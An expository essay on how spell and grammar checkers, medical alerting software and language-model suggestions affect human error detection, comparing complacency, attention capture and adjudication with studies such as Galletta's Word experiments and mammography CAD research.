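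The task was unlike ordinary writing in other ways. The students edited a letter that somebody else had written, knew they were supposed to improve it, and had ten real errors to find on a single page, more than most writers would expect. They also had a reason to try hard, at least in the 2003 version. CBS News reported that they were promised course credit based on how well they did, though all of them received the same credit in the end. If the checker made even these students less careful, it might have a greater effect on someone who only wants to send the letter. No one has shown that from these data, however, and a writer who knows what the letter is supposed to say might do better than the students did.

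The even split between the three kinds of item made the analysis easier, but no real checker produces errors in those proportions, and whether a checker helps or harms overall depends on them. The split may also have affected how the students behaved, since a person who sees five bad suggestions on one page has good reason to stop trusting the software. The students still accepted some of them, which suggests that one page of poor advice is not enough to make people wary, though perhaps they did not recognise the advice as poor.

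The result for false alarms should be read differently from the result for unmarked errors. Students with the checker off had little reason to change "has" in the sentence about Bales, so they were almost certain to leave it alone. Students with the checker on could only do as well or worse, so the comparison was likely to count against the checker even if only a few people accepted a few bad suggestions. The harm was real, since those students made correct text incorrect. The most useful figure would be how many of the five suggestions the average student accepted, but the researchers did not give it in their text.

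The claim that verbal skill gave no protection against false alarms is weaker still. It rests mainly on the 37 students who saw the marks, and with so few students split into two groups, a modest advantage for the stronger ones could easily go undetected. Some of the suggestions were also hard to reject without a firm grasp of grammar. The Daily Northwestern gives an example in which Word suggested changing "managers" to "manager's" in "What decision should the organization's managers make". Many people who write well are unsure about apostrophes, and a suggestion from Word might be enough to change their minds.

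The researchers scored only the edited letters. They did not time the students, track their eyes or record which sentences they reread. A student who left "rolls" in place may have skipped the sentence because the software had not marked that word, read it closely but thought only about "has", or run out of patience after dealing with ten underlines. The team called this overreliance, and it may well have been, but the experiment did not measure how carefully the students read or how much they trusted the software.

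### Opposite retellings

In the 2005 paper, everyone worked in Word, and The Daily Northwestern correctly reported that the students without the checker had it deactivated. The magazine WORLD's *Bouncing spell check* instead called those students "pen-and-paper types". That would make the experiment a comparison of paper with screen, and people may proofread differently on the two.

Researchers have also disagreed about the main result. Panko (2007) used the experiment in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* to argue that companies should not expect too much of software that looks for errors in spreadsheets. The students edited an existing letter, but Panko says they wrote with or without a grammar checker, and that those who had one made more grammatical errors, often because they accepted incorrect suggestions. Students with the checker did spoil correct text by following bad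 advice, but they also left fewer correctly marked errors uncorrected. Panko does not mention that benefit, or that the stronger students did worse on unmarked errors when they had the checker.

Wei and Nishimoto (2026), in *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword*, write that Galletta's team found that spell-checking tools "significantly improve document quality" and reduce the user's mental burden. The claim about quality is true only for errors that the software marked correctly. The team did not measure mental effort, so the experiment provides no basis for the claim about mental burden.

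Panko's reference list and Wei and Nishimoto's both include the 2005 paper, *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* This rules out the explanation that Panko had read the 2005 paper and Wei and Nishimoto the 2003 one, whose abstract does report a general improvement. The 2005 paper's title alone makes it an unlikely source for the claim that checkers simply improve documents.

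## Why writers overlook errors the checker leaves unmarked

In the 2005 experiment, strong students missed more unmarked errors when Word's checker was on. Their edited letters could not show whether they skimmed the text, looked mainly at the underlined parts, or noticed a doubtful word such as "rolls" and decided that Word would have marked it if it were wrong. The difference matters because a reminder to read carefully might help a writer who skims but would do little for one who read the word and misjudged it.

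### Three explanations and their predictions

The usual explanation is complacency. Writers trust the checker to find the errors, so they search less. If this is right, they should miss more errors throughout the text, even on pages with no marks. They should read faster with the checker on, and those who trust it most should miss the most. Writers should also miss errors they would have recognised at once had they read the sentence properly, such as "please fined attached".

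*But spell checker always corrects witch words eye misspelled* compared good and poor spellers with and without a spell checker, and found that poor spellers were more likely than good ones to report putting less effort into spelling when they had it. This supports the general idea that checkers make writers complacent, but not the proposal by Galletta's team that strong writers are the ones who stop looking. The finding also covers only reported effort, and a person can take less trouble over spelling while typing and still reread the page carefully.

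A checker's underlines can distract writers from unmarked errors even if the writers don't trust the checker. A coloured underline stands out from black text and draws the eye, and deciding what to do about it takes time and patience. This leaves less attention for the unmarked text. If this is why writers overlook unmarked errors, they should miss the most close to the marks and on pages with many marks, and they should read a page without marks as carefully as they would with the checker off. Even random underlines that the writer knew to be meaningless should do some harm.

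In the third explanation, adjudication, the writer reads a word and suspects it is wrong, but takes the absence of a mark as evidence that it is right. Reading speed need not change. If this explanation is correct, writers should still fix obvious errors and let through only those they are unsure about.

The known errors from Galletta's experiment include some that a good writer might be unsure about, such as "role-out", and some that a good writer would almost certainly catch on a careful reading, such as "please fined attached", from the 2003 version. If the checker made strong students miss "fined" more often, that would be evidence against adjudication, whereas an effect only on words like "role-out" would be evidence against complacency. The researchers combined each student's five unmarked errors into a single score, so their results cannot show which explanation is better.

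Writers may also overlook unmarked errors because they are rare. Kunar (2022) notes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that people miss a high proportion of targets that seldom appear. A checker that marks most errors leaves few for the writer to find alone. In Galletta's experiment, Word halved the number that students had to find alone. An ordinary draft would have far fewer unmarked errors, and reading for a long time without finding any could make even a writer who doesn't particularly trust the software search less carefully.

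### What a missing mark is worth

Adjudication can sound like a lapse of judgement, but it starts from sound reasoning. Suppose a writer is 50% sure that a word is wrong, and that the checker marks 90% of errors and 5% of correct words. The word has no mark. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

P(wrong | no mark) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

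The chance that the word is wrong has dropped from 50% to about 10%, and a busy writer can reasonably move on.

The trouble is that 90% is an average. Suppose nine out of ten of this writer's errors are ordinary misspellings, of which the checker marks 99%, and the tenth is a valid-word error such as "role" for "roll", of which it marks only 10%. The overall rate is still 90%. For a suspected valid-word error, though, the correct calculation is

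P(wrong | no mark) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

For valid-word errors, a missing mark is almost no evidence that the text is correct, so the writer should be nearly as suspicious as before the check. A writer who relies on the average for all types of error will underestimate this risk by a factor of five. With these figures, about ten of every eleven unmarked errors are valid-word errors, so the average is most misleading for the errors that the writer has to catch without the checker.

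Writers may come to trust unmarked words without calculating the odds, because years of use have shown them that such words are usually fine. Being told that the software is accurate might strengthen this habit. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) in which people were worse at detecting cancer when they had information about the AI system's accuracy. The researchers attributed this to over-reliance, which could mean that people applied an overall figure to individual cases where it did not hold, but could equally mean that they searched less.

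The same calculation shows whom adjudication would harm. The table assumes that every writer takes the missing mark at its average value.

| Writer's initial belief that the word is wrong | Belief after seeing no mark |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 30% |
| 95% | 67% |
| 99% | 91% |

If each of them changes a word when it seems more likely to be wrong than right, the writer who starts at 5% leaves the error in place with or without a checker, and the writers who start at 95% and 99% correct it either way. The writer who starts at 80% would correct it without the checker but leaves it alone when the checker doesn't mark it.

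Relying on the checker to settle doubts therefore does the most harm to writers who know enough to suspect an error but not enough to be certain. Weaker students lose less when the checker leaves an error unmarked, because they would not have corrected it anyway. This could explain the result of the 2005 experiment even if the groups did not differ in trust or laziness.

Complacency leads to the same prediction about weaker students, but a different one about the very best writers. Someone who is certain that "role-out" is wrong doesn't need the checker to adjudicate, but can still skim past the error. The 2005 experiment used two broad groups, so it cannot show whether the best writers do this.

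### Three routes to a missed error

Alberdi and colleagues diagrammed the ways alerting software can lead people to miss things. The diagram has three direct routes to this error. Their main example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the breast X-rays used in cancer screening, but each route has an equivalent in proofreading.

One reason is that people stop searching before they have looked through all the material. Another is that they misuse the prompts as a diagnosis. The screening software was meant to draw specialists' attention to areas they might have overlooked. A specialist who had already decided to call a patient back for tests was not supposed to reverse that decision because there was no prompt. A writer who corrects "role-out" and then changes it back because Word had not marked it makes the same mistake.

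In the last route, people need stronger suspicion before they act without a prompt, so they never make the decision that the software might overturn. A specialist who would once have called back a patient with a mildly suspicious X-ray waits to see whether the software marks it. A writer who would once have looked up a doubtful word now looks up only very doubtful ones. Adjudication covers both this route and explicit misuse, while complacency and attention capture both lead to reduced search.

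Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" partly because it blames the user, but they also argue that it covers too few cases. Time pressure alone can cut a search short, and software creates time pressure when people have to examine many false alarms. Making a checker more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, which can leave the writer less time to find the errors it still misses. A writer who misses errors for lack of time is not relying on the checker. In the mammography research by Alberdi and colleagues, the software affected specialists even when they said they did not trust it, and uncertainty could make people rely on a tool they considered unreliable.

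Writers may also have good reasons to search less. If a checker has already found nine-tenths of the errors, rereading the page will turn up about a tenth as many as it would have without the checker, and the writer may have more useful things to do. Gadala (2017), in *Automation Bias*, a doctoral thesis on why computer advice leads to mistakes, points out that calling people complacent is justified only if they check less than the optimal amount for the particular system. Nobody seems to have worked out that amount for a business letter. A writer who reads an email once and a contract three times may be dividing effort sensibly, but will still miss some errors.

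The raised threshold is the least obvious of the three routes, and Gadala tested it directly. Eye specialists judged whether patients at risk of glaucoma should have treatment, and later saw a computer's estimate of each patient's risk. In one condition they knew from the start that they would see the estimate, and in the other they did not. Twenty-three of them judged ten cases in each condition. Before seeing any estimate, they chose treatment in 49.6% of cases when they expected one and 58.3% when they did not.

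The computer had not yet contributed anything, so bad advice or distracting marks cannot explain the difference. Expecting help was apparently enough to make the specialists hold back. However, the experiment was small, and the specialists knew they could revise each decision afterwards, so waiting was fairly harmless. A writer with a checker running has no such second stage, and one who waits for a prompt won't get it if the checker doesn't mark a valid-word error.

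### The same pattern in breast screening

The best evidence that alerting software can harm skilled people more than others comes from mammography. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a British experiment in which 50 professionals each examined X-rays from 180 patients, 60 of whom had cancer, once with marking software and once without. The original researchers had found no significant average effect of the software, and no sign that it affected able and less able professionals differently.

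Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses had cancelled each other out. They rated each professional by the proportion of cancers caught without the software minus the proportion of healthy patients wrongly called back. They rated each cancer by how many professionals missed it without the software. They then estimated how the software's effect varied with both ratings.

The software raised the proportion of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 2.8) for the 44 less able professionals and the 45 easier cancers. It lowered the proportion by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7) for the six most able and the 15 harder cancers. Because the gain applies to nearly 2,000 readings and the loss to only about 90, the result was roughly 32 extra detections and 13 extra misses.

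The software was weakest on the cancers people most needed help with. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. (These add up to 41, although the paper elsewhere counts 45 correctly marked cancers.) Without the software, the six most able professionals caught 40% of the harder cancers and the others caught 29%. Even good judges are often unsure about such cases, and most of them had no correct mark. Adjudication should do the most harm under these conditions. A checker that marks "recieved" but misses "role-out" puts a good writer in much the same position.

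There are several reasons for caution. The researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the software appeared to help and hurt, which tends to exaggerate such differences. A group of six is also very small, and people picked for doing best on one occasion will probably do a little worse on another. The researchers thought this decline was unlikely to matter because their measure of ability was not significantly related to the proportion of cancers each person caught unaided, but the p-value of 0.08 leaves some doubt. When they separated cancers that the software had marked correctly from those it had not, the effect on the most able professionals was not significant in either set. The analysis links the harm to difficult cancers and only indirectly to missing marks.

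Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used a set of X-rays with many cancers that the detection software had failed to mark properly. Radiologists caught significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it.

The medical magazine Patient Care reported a similar result from another study. Of the cancers the software marked, doctors caught 82.7% without its help and 83.1% with it. Of those it left unmarked, they caught 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. The software's effect differed significantly between the two groups. The marks hardly helped with cancers that most doctors would have caught anyway, and the lack of a mark made the harder cancers easier to miss.

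None of this shows how the doctors went wrong. They may have looked at an unmarked tumour and dismissed it, or given that part of the image less attention. Screening also differs from editing in the consequences of a mistake and in the limit on how many patients a clinic can call back. But in both, the software misses roughly the same cases as its users do.

### Clinicians who marked fewer terms themselves

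An experiment with medical notes is closer to proofreading, because participants had to search text for things that software had left unmarked. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 medical students and graduates to find every clinical term in a set of hospital notes and link each to an entry in a medical vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In the second stage, most of them received notes in which the software had boxed about three-quarters of the terms and suggested an entry for each. They could accept, change or delete the software's annotations, and they had to find the remaining terms themselves.

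People who had the suggestions marked a median of 58% of the remaining terms, while those without them marked 74%. Only three people worked without suggestions, so this comparison is weak by itself, but everyone had also worked without them in the first stage. Compared with their own first-stage results on similar terms, people with suggestions found an average of 12% fewer, and only one of them improved. The three without suggestions found 4% more.

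Participants didn't notice that they were finding fewer of the terms the software had left unboxed. In the exit survey, they all said the boxes had made those terms easier to find. One participant claimed to have double-checked for terms the software had missed, but had gone from finding 63% of them to 37%. If writers are equally unaware that they are overlooking more errors, asking them whether they still proofread will not reveal much.

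The result fits reduced search better than adjudication. Some of the fastest participants dealt with all the boxes first and then scanned the rest, much as a writer might clear the underlines before giving the page a quick look. The loss was greatest for multi-word terms. Participants with suggestions found a median of 31% of these, compared with 64% for those without. Everyone without suggestions marked "RV thrombus", a clot in the heart's right ventricle, but fewer than half of those with suggestions did. Perhaps the software had boxed part of some phrases, which made them look finished.

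Unlike in the proofreading and mammography results, the loss here showed no relation to how well people had done before. This is only weak evidence against the idea that aids mainly harm skilled people, because a moderate relation could easily go undetected with so few participants. People who used the suggestions still ended up with slightly more correct annotations overall, counting the terms the software had boxed.

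The first stage of the experiment offers better evidence of adjudication. When a participant highlighted a term, the software listed ten possible entries, and the participant could choose one or search for another. People quickly learned which terms the software handled well. They searched further for only 17% of the terms where the list contained the right answer, but for more than 80% of those the software couldn't handle.

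For one group, Levy and colleagues removed the right answer from some lists that would normally have included it. The participants searched further in 73% of these cases, less often than they did for terms they expected the software to get wrong. They found the right entry for an average of 53% of these terms, compared with 76% in the other groups. In most of the failures, participants settled for a related entry, but a few took the right answer's absence from the list to mean that the vocabulary had no entry for the term.

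These clinicians had an advantage over the writer in the Bayesian example because they adjusted their trust to the type of term. They could do this because they could see when a list had no good answer. A sentence with an unmarked error looks just like a correct one, so writers have much less chance to learn which kinds of error their checker misses.

### Experts and practice

That lack of feedback may help explain why experience does not solve the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on aviation and other fields, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. When using a checker, a writer mostly sees correct marks and unmarked words that are fine, and so mainly learns that the software is usually right.

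Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for people's attention. According to Gadala, they saw it more as a decision to direct attention elsewhere than as a passive lapse. Gadala also discusses a later review by Lyell, which found that people make errors with automated advice even when they have only one task, particularly in health care.

Proofreading is a single task if the writer only has to find errors. But a writer who is still composing, or deciding what to do about ten underlines while reading for sense, is doing at least two things at once. If competition for attention is the main cause, writers should miss more unmarked errors when the checker marks the text during drafting than when it does so during a separate final read. The 2005 experiment did not make that comparison, because everyone edited a finished letter.

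It is also unclear how far the conclusion about experts applies to professional editors. Watching an automated system is only part of a pilot's job, whereas finding errors is an editor's main skill, and many editors know from their work what a checker fails to mark. In the Bayesian example, they may use the right figure for the type of error, or be so sure of the correct word that a missing mark makes no difference. The underlines could still distract them.

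### How to tell the explanations apart

Counting missed errors can show that a checker does harm, but not why, because every explanation predicts that writers will miss more errors. To separate the causes, researchers need records of what people looked at, or versions of the text for which the explanations predict different results.

| Test | Complacency | Attention capture | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
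| Time spent on unmarked text | Shorter everywhere | Shorter, mainly near marks | About the same |
| Gaze at an error the writer missed | Brief or absent | Brief or absent | Normal or longer |
| Text described as already checked, with no marks shown | More errors missed | No effect | More doubtful errors missed |
| Marks that the writer knows are random | No effect | More errors missed | No effect |
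| Errors that are obvious once seen | Missed more often | Missed more often | Still corrected |

Eye-tracking, which records where a person looks and for how long, would supply the data for the first two rows. It has already been useful in studying other kinds of automation. Gadala cites research in which air traffic controllers who missed two aircraft on conflicting paths had looked at the radar display less often with automated support than when working manually, which is good evidence that they searched less. In another experiment she cites, older adults missed many of the software's mistakes even though they had monitored it sufficiently, so looking less cannot be the whole explanation.

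The same equipment could record people proofreading one text with and without a checker. If they barely glanced at "rolls", they did not weigh it up and decide to trust Word. If they stopped at it, went back to it and left it unchanged, it becomes much more likely that they did. A long gaze would not prove this, because, as Gadala notes, people can look straight at a target without registering it, and a camera cannot show whether that happened or they decided to leave the word alone.

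Asking people about individual words would help fill this gap. After the editing task, the experimenter could turn off the marks, point to each missed error along with some correct words, and ask how likely each is to be wrong. Someone who immediately corrects "rolls" probably did not notice the error the first time. Someone who hesitates may have noticed it but left it because it was unmarked. The correct words are necessary because being asked about a word is itself a reason to suspect it. Gadala suggests giving people a dictionary and recording which words they look up. Fewer searches for doubtful unmarked words would point to a raised threshold, especially if eye-tracking showed that people had read those words as carefully as before.

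Mistaken changes to correct, unmarked words could also help show whether writers skip text when the checker is on or read everything but need stronger grounds to change an unmarked word. If they skip a fifth of the text, good and bad corrections to unmarked words should both fall by about a fifth. If they need stronger grounds, bad corrections should fall by a larger proportion than good ones, because people tend to be less sure of the bad ones. Harris and Perfetti's students wrongly marked only two or three words in 14 pages, so this test would need many more participants than the 65 in the 2005 experiment.

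## How writers decide whether to accept a suggestion

Unlike an unmarked error, a suggestion is visible, so the writer has to respond to it, even if only by ignoring it. The writer can accept bad advice, as students in the 2005 experiment did when they changed correct text that Word had flagged, or reject good advice and leave a real error in place. A checker can also flag a real error but suggest the wrong correction. If a student types "fantic" for "frantic" and accepts "fanatic", the new mistake is worse than the original.

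How willing a writer should be to accept depends on how often the checker is right and how much harm a wrong change would do. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is right, G the gain from accepting a right one and L the loss from accepting a wrong one. Accepting is worthwhile when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

The dissertation *Automated writing evaluation for formative second language assessment* compared Grammarly's feedback on 53 student essay drafts with human annotators' and found that 91% of Grammarly's corrections were right. At that rate, a writer who can't tell whether a suggestion is right should accept it, unless a wrong change would do about ten times as much harm as a right one would do good. Changing a surname in a job application might do that much harm, but adding an unnecessary comma would not.

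A writer who judges each suggestion will make more correct decisions than one who accepts them all only if they reject more bad suggestions than good ones. Suppose 91 of 100 suggestions are right, and a careful writer rejects half of the bad ones but also a fifth of the good ones. That writer makes about 77 correct decisions, compared with 91 for someone who accepts everything.

### Skill and readiness to accept

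A writer who accepts most bad suggestions may be unable to recognise them, or may have doubts but be inclined to accept anyway. Psychologists separate these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements. Applied to suggestions, it starts from two percentages: H, the share of good suggestions that a person accepts, and F, the share of bad ones. The function z converts a percentage to a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

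discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

readiness to accept = ½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A writer who accepts 84% of good suggestions and 50% of bad ones has a discrimination of 1 and a readiness of 0.5. A writer who accepts 50% of good suggestions and 16% of bad ones has the same discrimination but a readiness of −0.5. The two are equally good at telling good suggestions from bad, but the first accepts suggestions more readily.

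Researchers call a writer's readiness to accept suggestions "bias", although it is not necessarily a fault. A strong bias towards accepting is sensible when the checker is nearly always right.

### Experiments with a fictional aid

Zijlstra and Payne (2025), in *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, adapted signal detection theory to measure how readily people accept advice about spelling and grammar. Participants made a series of judgements about language with help from a made-up text-editing aid, whose reliability varied between groups. The researchers also took account of how much participants trusted similar systems before the task and how capable they believed themselves to be.

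People's readiness to accept a suggestion (their bias) differed significantly between the groups, depending on the quality of their aid. Trust in similar systems also affected it, but the researchers found no evidence that people's belief in their own ability did. Participants were overconfident overall, but they were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, which suggests that they had some sense of when they were guessing. Those with a more reliable aid felt surer of their answer when they accepted its advice than when they rejected it.

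The experiment grew out of Zijlstra's doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence* (2022), which reports five closely related experiments. Participants either chose the better of two similar sentences or decided whether a single sentence was correct. An automated aid offered suggestions, each with an estimate of how likely it was to be right. People with a more reliable aid accepted its advice more readily, although nobody told them how often it had been right.

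They may have judged the aid by the sentences they were sure about, since an aid that gets those right is probably worth following on the others. The aid's estimates of its own accuracy may have helped them too. But how well a writer can judge a checker this way depends on their own knowledge. Someone who wrongly believes "there" is correct will count a good correction as the software's mistake.

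More reliable advice improved people's performance, their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own answers, but they still used a highly reliable aid less than they should have. Overconfidence could explain this. For example, a person who is right 75% of the time but believes the figure is 95% will overrule an aid that is right 90% of the time whenever they disagree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the aid will be right in three out of four of those disagreements. Zijlstra's participants tended to think they were better than average. They also overestimated their chances of being right when asked during the task, but less so when they estimated afterwards how many answers they had got right.

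Trust in similar systems affected performance less than Zijlstra had expected from earlier research. This is compatible with the 2025 finding that trust affects bias, because a more trusting person accepts more advice, both good and bad, and the gains and losses partly cancel out. Belief in one's own ability also had less effect than expected, though Zijlstra thought it might matter more when the advice is weak and people have to rely on their own skills.

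*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a web experiment with 290 people that compared software that recommends an answer with software that helps people weigh the evidence for different hypotheses. Both groups performed equally well, but the people who received recommendations were satisfied with less evidence, a difference that counting correct answers alone would not have revealed.

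Zijlstra's experiments give little support to the idea that people blindly obey a checker. However, participants had to judge every item, so they could not miss an error, as writers do, by skipping a sentence that had no underline. A person editing a letter judges only the passages that the checker marks or that they notice themselves. The same person could therefore be too sceptical of suggestions and too trusting of unmarked text.

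Levy and colleagues' experiment with hospital notes had a similar result. Participants with suggestions overlooked more of the terms that the software had not boxed, but they did not accept every suggestion. One participant thought 95% of the suggested labels were correct but accepted only about 80% of them.

### Language learners and wrong advice

People writing in a second language often have to judge advice about rules they have not fully learned. Lavolette, Polio and Kahng (2015), in *The Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Feedback and Students' Responses to It*, studied 32 students, most of them Chinese speakers, in academic writing classes at an American university. The students revised their essays with Criterion, an ETS program that underlines a suspected error, names its type and sometimes suggests a correction. The researchers had told them in a training session that Criterion was sometimes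 wrong and had shown them examples.

The researchers checked 1,540 of Criterion's marks. They judged that 75% were correct, 14% identified a real error but mislabeled it, and 11% were false alarms. In one false alarm, Criterion reported a preposition error in a correct sentence about citizens who "do not have to worry about their futures".

Students made a relevant change in response to 73% of the correct marks and 56% of the false alarms (63 of 112). The researchers counted any related change without judging whether it was an improvement, so the changes made after false alarms did not necessarily harm the text; some students may have replaced one correct form with another. They also had an incentive to change something, since Criterion scored each revision and the researchers hoped that students would want to raise their scores.

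Students also often ignored good advice, making no relevant change after 27% of the correct marks and 41% of those about capital letters, which should have been among the easiest to fix. Individual students acted on anywhere from 16% to 96% of the correct marks. Levy and colleagues also found large differences between people. Those who accepted more of the software's wrong boxes tended to accept more of its wrong labels too (a correlation of 0.70), so readiness to accept may be partly a personal habit.

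The students in Lavolette's study acted on about two-thirds of the errors the checker correctly flagged in their first essay, and about four-fifths in their last. They may have become better at recognising good advice, or just more willing to follow any advice. The second explanation would be more likely if the share of false alarms they acted on rose by a similar amount.

Liu and Yu (2022), in *L2 learners' engagement with automated feedback*, looked more closely at what learners do with wrong advice. They tracked the eye movements of 24 Chinese students of English who were revising essays with Write & Improve, a checker from Cambridge University Press & Assessment. The checker proposed specific corrections for some errors, while for others it flagged a word and briefly explained the problem but left the student to fix it. The corrections were right 83% of the time and the flags only 55%.

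On average, students accepted 94% of the checker's right corrections and 81% of its wrong ones. They acted on 75% of its right flags and 64% of its wrong ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the checker gave only 25 wrong corrections and 49 wrong flags, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Students also spent longer reading wrong advice. They averaged 20 seconds on wrong corrections and 15 on right ones, and 29 seconds on wrong flags and 19 on right ones. These differences were not significant either.

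Interviews suggest that many students doubted the checker's feedback. It flagged "according to" in places where two human raters found the phrase acceptable. Students kept returning to this flag because their teachers had never marked the phrase as wrong. All but two changed it anyway, by altering the spelling or substituting a phrase such as "based on", and none of the changes improved the text. One student chose "based on" without knowing whether it differed from "according to".

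These students questioned the advice before giving in, so their acceptance was not "blind." They had few ways to check the advice because Liu and Yu did not allow dictionaries or phones during the session. At home, some of them might have looked up their original phrase and kept it.

In other studies, learners ignored much of the advice. Liu and Yu cite Bai and Hu (2017), whose students acted on only 11.5% of the feedback from Pigai, the most widely used checker of this kind in China. About 60% of the resulting revisions were good. The 11.5% figure covers both correct and incorrect advice, so the students may have been rightly sceptical or may have ignored a lot of useful help. Some of Pigai's feedback concerns synonyms and common word combinations, which students may have treated as optional. Other researchers found that learners using Criterion and My Access acted on about half of the feedback.

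Part of this variation may come from how much learners trust a particular tool. In *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing*, Ranalli (2021) recorded six Mandarin-speaking university students as they went through Grammarly's suggestions on their own coursework, then interviewed them about their choices. Earlier studies had attributed better use of such feedback to better English, but Ranalli found that trust mattered more. The students treated the suggestions as a proofreading service and made little effort to learn from them, perhaps because most came with a correction ready to accept.

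Language skill probably still matters. Liu and Yu describe a study by Koltovskaia (2020) of two students who used Grammarly. The more proficient student checked the suggestions against prior knowledge and the internet, while the other felt overwhelmed and accepted them blindly. The two studies, one of six students and the other of two, are too small to show whether trust or proficiency matters more.

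Ranalli's emphasis on trust need not conflict with Zijlstra's finding that it had little effect, because they studied different things. Zijlstra measured trust in similar systems and looked at how well people performed, while Ranalli asked about trust in the actual feedback and looked at what people accepted. A student could trust Grammarly's feedback on articles after seeing it work, whatever their general opinion of checkers.

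### Flawed suggestions from a language model

Language models also give advice about content, which a writer can't check in a dictionary or grammar book. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which students on a data science course at an American university each wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed the model to make four of the suggestions flawed. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. An on-screen note warned that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

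The 65 students who simply accepted or rejected each suggestion took 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Twenty of them accepted all eight, typically in under a minute and apparently without much thought. The other 45 typically took about two minutes and were more selective, but they still accepted roughly 49% of the flawed suggestions, along with 73% of the sound ones.

Another 64 students had to write a reason for each decision. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions and 41% of the flawed ones, so many students could recognise bad advice when they had to think about it. Their reasons for accepting flawed suggestions were mostly vague, such as "it's reasonable". Some relied on a general rule, such as "extra evidence always nice", without asking whether this particular evidence was good. The students were best at explaining what was wrong with the illogical interpretation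 of results, perhaps because they could see the flaw in the suggestion itself.

The formulas for discrimination and readiness put these results and those for language learners on the same scale.

| Study and type of advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Discrimination | Readiness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavolette and colleagues: marks from Criterion | 73% | 56% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
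| Liu and Yu: flagged words | 75% | 64% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Liu and Yu: specific corrections | 94% | 81% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Tao and colleagues: no reasons required | 81% | 65% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Tao and colleagues: written reasons required | 86% | 41% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages and, for the language learners, count any change made in response to the advice as acceptance. Still, every group except the students who had to give reasons was poor at telling good advice from bad. Writers were by far the most ready to accept advice when the software supplied a specific correction. Liu and Yu's students were only slightly better at spotting bad corrections than bad flags, but they were much more inclined to accept the corrections.

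Half of the suggestions in Tao's experiment were flawed, compared with about 9% of Grammarly's. The students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, but the same habits would do less damage with a tool that made fewer of them. The students might also have been more careful with a graded assignment than with a class exercise.

### Professional reviewers of translations

Lin, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Correction of Human Translations*, tested nine professional translators, who should be much better at judging suggestions. The translators reviewed German versions of a sportswear company's marketing text. Software compared each translation with the English original and proposed corrections, which the translators saw for a random half of the sentences. They had to accept or reject each suggestion before they could make other changes.

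Reviewers accepted 79% of the suggestions but saved no time. Their median review time was 367 milliseconds per character with suggestions and 361 without, a difference well within chance. The median was 328 when they accepted a suggestion and 841 when they rejected one, or about 33 seconds against 84 for a 100-character sentence. Reviewers seem to have saved time on good suggestions and lost it on bad ones, although the sentences with rejected suggestions may have been harder to begin with.

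In a survey afterwards, five of the nine reviewers said that reliability was critical. One explained that they took longer to check each suggestion after seeing several incorrect ones, and that they had to reread the whole sentence anyway in case the software had missed something. This precaution was reasonable, because across all the test sentences from the same company, the software made only about 9% of the corrections that a human reviewer had made. The sentences in the experiment had more suggestions than usual, but reviewers still could not assume that a sentence was finished once they had dealt with them.

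The suggestions improved the translations. Another translator ranked the nine reviewed versions of each sentence, and those produced with suggestions had a median rank of first, compared with second for those without. This translator had also reviewed the company's reference translations, so the ranking favored the same conventions the software had learned. Reviewers also typed less when they had suggestions.

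Three reviewers thought that suggestions could make them more alert to errors elsewhere, though the researchers did not test this. The procedure may also have kept reviewers attentive, because they had to confirm each sentence before moving to the next. Someone rereading a letter in Word can pass over an unmarked sentence without deciding anything about it.

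## Wrong words inserted by software and left in the text

The translators who reviewed German marketing text had to accept or reject each correction before it took effect. A writer who uses a checker this way has both the old word and the proposed one on the screen. A bad suggestion gets into the text only if the writer accepts it, often in haste.

Autocorrect often changes a word while the writer is looking at the keys or thinking about the next word, so the change is easy to miss. A language model asked to improve a passage replaces all of it at once. Unless the program marks the differences, a reversed claim stands out no more than a smoother phrase, and the writer has to compare the two versions line by line to be sure of finding it.

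### The Cupertino effect

Some older checkers had "co-operation" in their word lists but not "cooperation". They marked the unhyphenated word as an error and suggested "Cupertino", the name of a city in California. According to *When Spellcheckers Attack*, an OUPblog column by the dictionary editor Ben Zimmer, writers and translators for the European Union named the resulting mistakes the Cupertino effect.

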